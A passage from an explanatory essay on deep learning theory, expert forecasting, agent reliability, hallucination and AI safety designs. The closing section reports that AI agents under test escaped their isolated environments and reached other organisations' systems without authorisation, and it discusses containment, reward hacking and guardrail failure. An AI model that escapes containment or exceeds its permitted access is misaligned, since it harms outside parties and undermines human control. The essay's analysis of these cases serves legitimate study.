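Rahimi's description still fits in 2026. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic, but they write that people still train networks with methods found "largely through trial and error" and that theory has little influence on daily practice. They expect a theory that resembles physics, because researchers can record every weight at every step and look for regularities. Developers can already transfer good settings from a small model to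 a large one, and scaling laws help them decide how to use their computing power. Like LeCun, Simon and colleagues point out that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. They also hope such a theory will give work on AI safety the rigorous foundation it doesn't yet have.

### Jordan's objection to the goal

Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the field has the wrong aim. His essay "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" (2018) begins with his wife's ultrasound fourteen years earlier, which showed white spots around the baby's heart. A geneticist told the couple that the spots were a marker for Down syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. They could find out for certain with amniocentesis, but about 1 in 300 of these tests killed the fetus.

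Jordan found that the link came from a British study done ten years earlier, on a machine with lower resolution than the hospital's. He suspected that the new machine was showing noise as white spots. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why diagnoses had gone up when the machine arrived. The couple declined the test and had a healthy daughter. Jordan estimated that thousands of people worldwide had received the same diagnosis that day, and that some babies had died needlessly.

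Some invented numbers show how a new machine could do this. Suppose 100 of 40,000 fetuses have the syndrome:

| Machine | Affected, with spots | Unaffected, with spots | Risk if spots appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 of 100 | 399 of 39,900 | 1 in 21 |
| New | 30 of 100 | 3,990 of 39,900 | 1 in 134 |

A doctor who relies on the old study will tell ten times as many parents of healthy babies that the risk is about 1 in 20. To prevent this, someone had to record which machine had produced the data and check whether the result still held for a new one, since a better learning algorithm wouldn't have helped.

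Jordan therefore wants an engineering discipline for systems that combine data, algorithms and people, much as chemical engineering grew out of chemistry. Grosz (2019) supports him in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article* and repeats his demand that such systems "should be built to work as claimed". Jordan objects to using the name "AI" for all of this work because it suggests that the aim is to imitate a person. Imitating people may not even help. For example, a network of driverless cars that share information could work more like air traffic control than like many separate skilled drivers.

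Better models don't refute this argument, which is about how people build and check whole systems. Jordan's forecasts are easier to challenge. The Institute (2021) quoted him as saying that "for the foreseeable future" computers would not match people at reasoning abstractly about real situations. Five years later that forecast looks much less safe, though he gave no date. His work on economics and AI doesn't depend on it. In 2021 he was working on markets in which software agents learn from experience what people want. In a 2025 paper, "A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI", he argued that much of human intelligence is social, and that designers should therefore build economic and social ideas into their algorithms.

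### A record of predictions

Experts' forecasts have been both too bold and too cautious. Two people in the table underestimated progress. They are Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of its time, and the mathematician Terence Tao, who was commenting on some of the hardest problems in FrontierMath. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's driverless-car project, and Raj Reddy, a pioneer of speech recognition who had already received a Turing Award in 1994, overestimated it.

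| Date | Forecast | Exact words | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Coulom, on when a program would beat a top Go player on equal terms | "I think maybe ten years" | Too cautious. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. |
| March 2016 | Urmson, on whether driverless cars were three years away or thirty | "it's a bit of both" | About right. Driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but most places still have none. |
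| August 2016 | Ford, on a car for taxi services | "fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation in 2021" | Wrong. In 2022 Ford stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the system. |
| 2016 | Hinton, on reading medical scans | "People should stop training radiologists now" | Wrong about jobs. He expected deep learning to do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. |
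| April 2019 | Elon Musk, on Tesla | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | Wrong. Tesla's first paid service began in 2025, with a few cars and an employee in each. |
| September 2022 | Reddy, on the next ten years | "even an illiterate person will be able to read any book" | Due in 2032. |
| November 2024 | Tao, on FrontierMath problems | "they will resist AIs for several years at least" | Too cautious. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a tier meant to be harder. |
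| June 2026 | LeCun, on AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" | "It's not going to happen next year" | Due at the end of 2027. |

LeCun also claimed that no language model trained on text would learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, but later models did. *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Reddy, after almost 60 years of work on language technology, was surprised to see it become practical in his lifetime.

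A list like this can't show which side forecasts better, because people remember striking failures and forget dull forecasts that came true. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts more systematically. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and people with excellent forecasting records gave 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from newer benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

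Coulom, Tao and the institute's experts underestimated how well machines would do on tests with clear rules, while Hinton, Ford and Musk overestimated how quickly machines would take over real-world work. These errors are compatible because a model can improve faster than experts expect while its effect on employment comes more slowly.

Radiology shows why. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that American programmes were offering a record 1,208 training places in radiology, and that radiologists earned $520,000 a year on average, 48% more than in 2015. She cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If software did all of that work instantly, the other 64% would remain, so each radiologist could handle at most 1.56 times as many patients. Hospitals would still need as many radiologists as before if the number of scans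 rose by 56%. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His mistake was therefore mostly about radiology. He knew a great deal about how well networks would learn to recognise images, but his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on what else they do, how hospitals buy software, who is liable for a missed tumour and how many scans patients will want.

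### Authority and money

People listen to the founders of deep learning because they were right about neural networks when most of their colleagues were wrong. This is a good reason to take them seriously, but one success is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. Suppose 10% of researchers have excellent judgement and a 50% chance of backing the winning method early, while the rest have a 10% chance. Only 36% of those who back the winner will have excellent judgement, and the others will have been lucky. Interviewers rarely seek out equally stubborn researchers whose methods failed.

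Fame may even make forecasts worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed the predictions of 284 political experts for about twenty years and found that those who appeared most in the media tended to be less accurate. Confident stories make better interviews, and that may well be true of AI too.

Authority should count for more when the claim is closer to the work that earned it. LeCun has spent decades training networks to form representations, so his warning that a JEPA can collapse deserves a lot of weight. His view that language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence is better informed than most, since his laboratory at Meta produced the first Llama models, but it is still a forecast about what thousands of other engineers will achieve. Sutton made his name with agents that learn from reward, so his expertise is further from language models, but the best parts of his case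 against them are arguments that anyone can check.

The critics also have money at stake. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which tells investors that systems built on language are fundamentally limited. According to Observer, the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, the largest seed round (first major investment) in the history of European start-ups. In June 2026, LeCun called Musk's xAI "kind of a failure" and warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, points out that LeCun is also "selling the alternative". Sutton also has a company that sells the kind of agent he recommends.

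The investment isn't strong evidence that LeCun is right. An investor who thought AMI Labs had a 5% chance of becoming worth $200 billion, and would otherwise be worth nothing, would put its expected value at $10 billion, almost three times what investors paid. (This ignores the years of waiting and any shares the company sells later.) Nvidia can profit whichever method wins, because it has invested in AMI Labs and earns far more from selling chips to the companies LeCun criticises.

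Those companies have a much larger interest in the opposite conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money on the expectation that language models will keep improving, so their forecasts deserve at least as much suspicion. These interests don't tell us who is right, but timing can help show whether money produced an opinion. LeCun argued for prediction-based learning in 2016 and published a detailed plan for world models in 2022, years before he had a company to finance. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Neither man seems to have adopted his main view for money, though having a company makes it harder to change one's mind.

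An employer can also influence how someone presents results. At a panel discussion in 2022, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Facebook automatically detected 96% of all hate speech, up from 40% about four years earlier. But Meta's published figure covered only the hate speech Facebook acted on, and measured how much of it the company's software found before any user reported it. A site that had 1,000 hateful posts and removed only 100 would also score 96% if its software found 96 of those 100 before users reported them.

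### The founders disagree

LeCun was the most optimistic speaker at the same panel, according to Communications of the ACM. He said people had often claimed deep learning couldn't do something, and that a few more years of work had usually proved them wrong. He and Bengio thought deep learning systems could learn to reason.

Language models then led them to different views. In May 2023 Hinton told The New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio, who had expected human-level AI to take decades, published a new estimate of 5 to 20 years. Also in May 2023, both signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In late 2024 Hinton estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs.

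LeCun told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that such fears were "complete B.S." He calls language models a dead end for human-level intelligence, though in June 2026 he said more mildly that improving them might be one path but was "kind of a slow way". He thinks Silicon Valley has become a "monoculture" that has bet everything on one approach. His own fear is that a few companies in America or China will control the assistants people get their information from, which he thinks would endanger culture and democracy.

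Saying a method is slow is a much weaker claim than saying it can't work. A slow method can still succeed first if companies spend enough on it, or if the faster one takes longer to develop than its inventor expects.

Sutton also rejects language models, but he doesn't expect AI to stay weak. He told Patel that people will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power. He therefore thinks that digital intelligence or enhanced humans will inevitably succeed humanity, and he encourages people to view this positively.

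Hinton and LeCun can't both be right about how soon AI will surpass people, and because their credentials are equal, an outsider can't use them to decide who is. But LeCun's objections wouldn't refute Hinton's warning even if they were correct, because a system can be dangerous without having every human ability. A language model that never learns to find its way around a kitchen can still write software that breaks into a hospital's computers.

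## Reliability of deployed systems

A company that lets an AI agent issue refunds needs to know how often the agent succeeds on average, whether it will do the same tomorrow, whether a reworded request confuses it, whether anyone can tell which of its decisions are wrong, and how much damage the wrong ones do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call the last four concerns consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took them from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which failures can kill people, and treat them as separate from capability, which is roughly the share of tasks a system gets right.

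### How a score of 90% can mislead

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent run will succeed on ten runs in a row only about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. But a 90% average can also come from an agent that always solves 90 of 100 tasks and never solves the other ten.

| | 90% chance on every task | Always solves the same 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
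| Tasks solved in all of ten runs | 35% | 90% |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten runs | almost 100% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The last row uses Rabanser and colleagues' formula. If an agent solves a task in a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs, its consistency on that task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, which is 1 if it always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent in the right-hand column is easier to work with, because a company can find the ten tasks it fails and give them to people. But high consistency isn't always desirable, since an agent that fails every time also scores 1, and a brainstorming tool is more useful if its ideas vary between runs.

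Robustness is an agent's score under changed conditions divided by its original score. If an agent solves 90% of tasks with their original wording and 63% after someone rephrases them, its robustness to wording is 0.7. Such an agent might book the right flight when asked for "Friday morning" and the wrong one when asked for "Friday AM".

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices, gets 900 right and reports 90% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its success rate, but someone who wants to find the 100 mistakes still has to check all 1,000. If it had reported lower confidence in each of the wrong ones, checking 100 would have been enough. Rabanser and colleagues use the term discrimination for this ability to separate successes from failures. They measure it by the chance that a random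 success received higher confidence than a random failure, so 0.5 means the confidence is useless for finding mistakes.

Safety here means only that failures do limited harm. Two agents that each make ten mistakes in 100 tasks both score 90%, even if one misfiles ten documents and the other misfiles nine and deletes the customer database. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability, which roughly mean that people can undo what a system does and keep control of it.

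### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even thorough testing on held-out data may not show how a network will behave in use, because the same training could have produced another network that scores the same but behaves differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data.

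Suppose a network rates skin lesions from two measurements, shape $x_1$ and colour $x_2$. In the training photographs, both measurements always equal the correct rating. The network outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the training photographs perfectly. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Starting weights of (0.8, 0) therefore end at (0.9, 0.1), and starting weights of (0, 0.8) end at (0.1, 0.9).

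Two networks, trained identically except for their random starting weights, correctly rate every held-out photograph from the clinic that supplied their training photographs. When the clinic buys a camera that adds 2 to every colour reading, one network's ratings are off by 0.2 and the other's by 1.8.

Underspecification differs from learning a shortcut that improves the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite one such shortcut, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks were informative, so any network with the best possible score would have used them, and every copy would have failed without them. When training is underspecified, the copies fail in different ways, and the training data provides no basis for choosing the good one.

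To detect this, the team trained copies of networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. A stress test may compare results for different groups of patients, replace the test set with pictures from another source, or change one detail of each example to see whether the answer changes. In every field, copies that scored the same on the ordinary test behaved differently on the stress tests.

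The findings also suggest that developers can often get the behaviour they want without giving up accuracy, but someone has to think of the right stress test first. A company that trains only one enormous model can't measure how much other models trained the same way would have varied. An update with the same benchmark scores may behave differently in a customer's application, and the customer may be the first to notice.

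### Why models guess

Unpredictable failures do more harm when a wrong answer looks like a right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute such errors to both pretraining and the way developers score models afterwards.

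Pretraining teaches a model to match the distribution of its training text. People who write about someone's birthday usually give the date, but no pattern predicts what that date is. A model that has never seen it can still write a sentence of the right form, with only one of the 365 possible dates being correct.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning the language model into a classifier. The classifier accepts a sentence as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They imagine testing it on a mixture of half true sentences and half random false ones, and prove that, approximately,

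$$\text{rate of false output} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{classifier's error rate}$$

If false sentences greatly outnumber true ones and a model's probabilities are well calibrated, which pretraining encourages, the model will produce falsehoods wherever it can't tell them from facts, even if its training text contained no errors. For facts without a pattern, the minimum error rate is about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound applies Good's 1953 estimate of unseen cases to facts instead of questions.

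The theorem doesn't depend on writing one token at a time, so it would also apply to a system that produced whole answers at once. False answers are still avoidable, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would match the training text very poorly.

Post-training could teach models to answer "I don't know" when they lack the answer, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a guess at any of the others has a 10% chance of being right. The model that answers "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60, while the model that guesses scores 64 on average.

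| Scoring rule | Admits ignorance | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each right answer | 60 | 64 |
| The same, minus 1 for each wrong answer | 60 | 28 |

A model that guesses scores higher under the usual rule, so a developer who trains for high scores will train the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few special tests for false answers can't outweigh all the others. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, that threshold is 75%.

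*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations besides this one. The first is a 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof counts any mismatch with the right answer as a hallucination, which seems to include saying "I don't know", so it doesn't rule out a model that avoids falsehoods by declining to answer. The second is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and training on those ratings makes models agreeable, which better benchmark scoring wouldn't fix.

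Majumdar also calculates how much missing information limits reliability. If eight answers were equally likely beforehand and the question narrows them to two, it has supplied two of the three bits needed to pick one, so the task's reliability ceiling is two thirds. A web search or a follow-up question can often supply the missing bit, but not when the right answer depends on taste.

### Has reliability kept up with capability?

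Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer service tasks. They ran each task five times. They also rephrased the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

The researchers concluded that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Agents handled broken tools well but often did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways. Calibration had improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules, though they still sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount.

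These are three of the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two sets of tasks:

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The most accurate agent's confidence was barely better than chance at separating its successes from its failures. The least accurate agent was nearly as consistent as the others, presumably because it kept failing the same tasks.

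How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale used. The most reliable agent's error rate is 70% lower than the least accurate agent's, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is 58% smaller, so the two reductions aren't dramatically different. But about three quarters of that gain in reliability comes from the predictability score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always claimed 90% confidence would score 0.32 at the least accurate agent's accuracy and 0.79 at the most reliable agent's, without getting any better at recognising its failures. The overall score may therefore make progress in reliability look larger than it was.

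The measurements have needed corrections. An earlier version reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Four readers then noticed that the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The corrected figures, which include newer models, range from 55% to 87%. The team also found that agents had been looking up some answers online, and blocked the sites. The team tested only one set-up for each set of tasks, and another might make the agents more reliable.

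In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they could be wrong if accuracy rises so far that the remaining errors hardly matter, however unpredictable they are. They think this would take between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work, and doubt that agents based on language models are on the way there. They also don't believe a straight-line projection of their results, which would give perfect reliability in about three years, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

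Some later evidence suggests that capability and consistency do improve together. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran five agents on tasks that required reproducing the results of scientific papers from the papers' code. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, though an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to be inconsistent. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence varied with the number of error messages they had encountered, which was unrelated to whether they succeeded. None was better than chance at identifying its own failures. Agents can therefore have far too little confidence as well as too much, and Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing doesn't explain why they have too little.

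Poor conditions can make an agent less consistent or prevent it from solving a task at all. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), up to 60% of calls to outside tools ran into a random error or delay. The share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three runs hardly changed, but the share they solved in all three dropped sharply. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that contained hazards. The success rate of the five best models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, mostly because of tasks they could no longer solve in any attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the ordinary tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones when given four attempts. The results may differ because a random failure can go away when the agent tries again, while a hazard built into the task remains.

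Systems are also less likely to succeed on longer tasks, as METR's time horizons show. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), ten models' average single-run success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones.

The newest models still have this problem. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Those 80 include tasks that models never fully solved as well as tasks they solved only in some runs, and the researchers had selected tasks that were hard for current models. They work for Toptal, which supplies freelance engineers and so has some commercial interest in finding tasks that engineers can do and models can't.

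### Testing a bridge by letting people use it

When their Turing Award was announced in March 2025, Barto and Sutton criticised how companies release AI. Barto told the Financial Times that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was "not good engineering practice". He compared it to building a bridge and testing it by having people use it.

Barto's criticism is compatible with releasing a system to a few people first and watching it closely. A company could defend such a release on the grounds that no laboratory test covers everything users will do, and that ruling out rare failures takes an enormous number of runs, but these reasons don't justify giving an untested system to everyone at once.

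How reliable a system needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but shouldn't work unsupervised. In a small randomised study by Nadgir and colleagues, people reproduced scientific results in less than half the time when they worked with an agent. The benefit shrinks if people have to check everything, so it matters a great deal whether an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures.

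When nobody checks a system's answers, customers bear the cost of its mistakes unless a court intervenes. Air Canada's chatbot told a man travelling to a family funeral that he could claim a reduced fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages. At the 2022 panel reported by Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Shannon Vallor had told LeCun that people choose how to build and deploy these systems and so remain fully responsible for them.

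### A planner with fixed limits

LeCun and Bengio both want safety to be part of a system's design. LeCun would add constraints to his planner, which searches for actions whose predicted result has a low cost. Besides the cost $C$ of missing its goal, the planner would have guardrails $G_i$ that users can't change:

$$\min_{a_1,\ldots,a_T} C(s_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_i(s_t) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } i \text{ and } t$$

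For a delivery robot, $C$ might be the distance left to the customer's door, and $G_1$ might be positive whenever the predicted position is within a metre of a person. The robot would then reject a quick route through a crowd. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to break its rules, because it has only learned to follow them. LeCun's guardrails would apply to the calculation of every action, so no prompt could switch them off. Engineers already use a similar method, model-predictive control, to keep temperatures and pressures in chemical plants within limits.

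But engineers have good equations for a chemical plant. A guardrail checks *predicted* states, so it fails whenever the world model wrongly predicts that an action is safe. Searching through many plans makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose 80 of the 800 plans a robot considers are dangerous, and the guardrail has a 99% chance of detecting each one. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.99^{80}$, or 55%. If the dangerous plans are also the quickest, the planner will choose one that got through. This is the same problem as training too long against a reward model. Harms such as deceiving someone or giving bad legal advice are also hard to express as a formula.

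The published experiments with V-JEPA 2, the best evidence so far for LeCun's kind of planner, didn't test whether guardrails would prevent harm.

### An AI without goals

Bengio thinks the danger comes from giving a system goals at all. In a 2025 paper, "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks", he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. One part would generate theories about the world and estimate how probable each one is given the data. Another would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions.

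It could also check the actions of other AI systems. For a proposed action $a$ and data $D$, it would estimate the probability of harm as

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau)$$

where $\tau$ stands for a theory. Suppose one theory has a probability of 95% and predicts harm with a probability of 0.1%, while a rival theory has a probability of 5% and predicts harm with a probability of 40%. The total is about 2.1%. If the developer had set the limit at 1%, the Scientist AI would block the action, whereas a system that trusted only the likelier theory would allow it.

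The design therefore deals with uncertainty in a way that a guardrail based on a single prediction doesn't. Its weaknesses are elsewhere:

- Anyone could turn it into an agent by asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer.
- Nobody can list every theory about the world, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum, and it could be wrong about unfamiliar cases.
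- A strict limit would block a lot of harmless work. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the checker catches 99% of harmful actions but also blocks 1% of harmless ones, it will block about 100 harmless actions for every harmful one.
- Companies want agents because agents can do paid work. By Sutton's definition, a system without goals also isn't intelligent.

The 2025 paper proposes a Scientist AI but doesn't report a working one. In an earlier theoretical paper, "Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?" (2024), Bengio and colleagues derived limits on the probability of harm and tested them on a toy problem in which an agent chooses between levers and a bad choice causes an explosion. The Scientist AI proposal, like LeCun's, needs an accurate model of the effects of actions and a usable definition of harm.

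### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had escaped their isolated environments and reached other organisations' systems without authorisation. Egan (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI* that Meta disclosed a similar case in August.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about these events. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and called the incidents totally preventable. He is confident even though he told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would eventually be as intelligent as people in every field.

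Hinton found the incidents "somewhat scary". He told CNN that as systems get smarter, they will form more complex intentions and get better at escaping control, and that people won't be able to contain them simply by outthinking them. He has also argued for giving AI something like maternal instincts so that it cares about people, but this is a goal that does not yet have a method.

Bengio's argument for Scientist AI came before these events but applies to them. In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues warned that systems trained to pursue goals may find unintended ways around human control. On this view, a better test environment is worth having but doesn't remove the cause of the problem, which is training systems to pursue goals.

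LeCun and Hinton could both be right about July. Poor containment can explain why those agents got out, and better agents may still get out of better containment later. They disagree about whether engineers can improve containment as fast as companies improve the agents. LeCun's remark about agents doing what people asked is less reassuring than he seems to think, because the boat that circled to collect bonuses also did what it was rewarded for. An agent that gets into someone else's computers by following its task literally needs the kind of limit that LeCun's design is supposed to provide, but nobody has yet shown that such a limit works in that kind of system.

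The incidents also suggest that limited systems are not necessarily safe. Unreliability makes a system less useful, but not much less dangerous if the system can keep trying. Hinton observed that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. A 2% success rate would make an agent useless as an employee, but an agent that breaks in on 2% of attempts would have an 87% chance of getting in at least once in 100 independent attempts.
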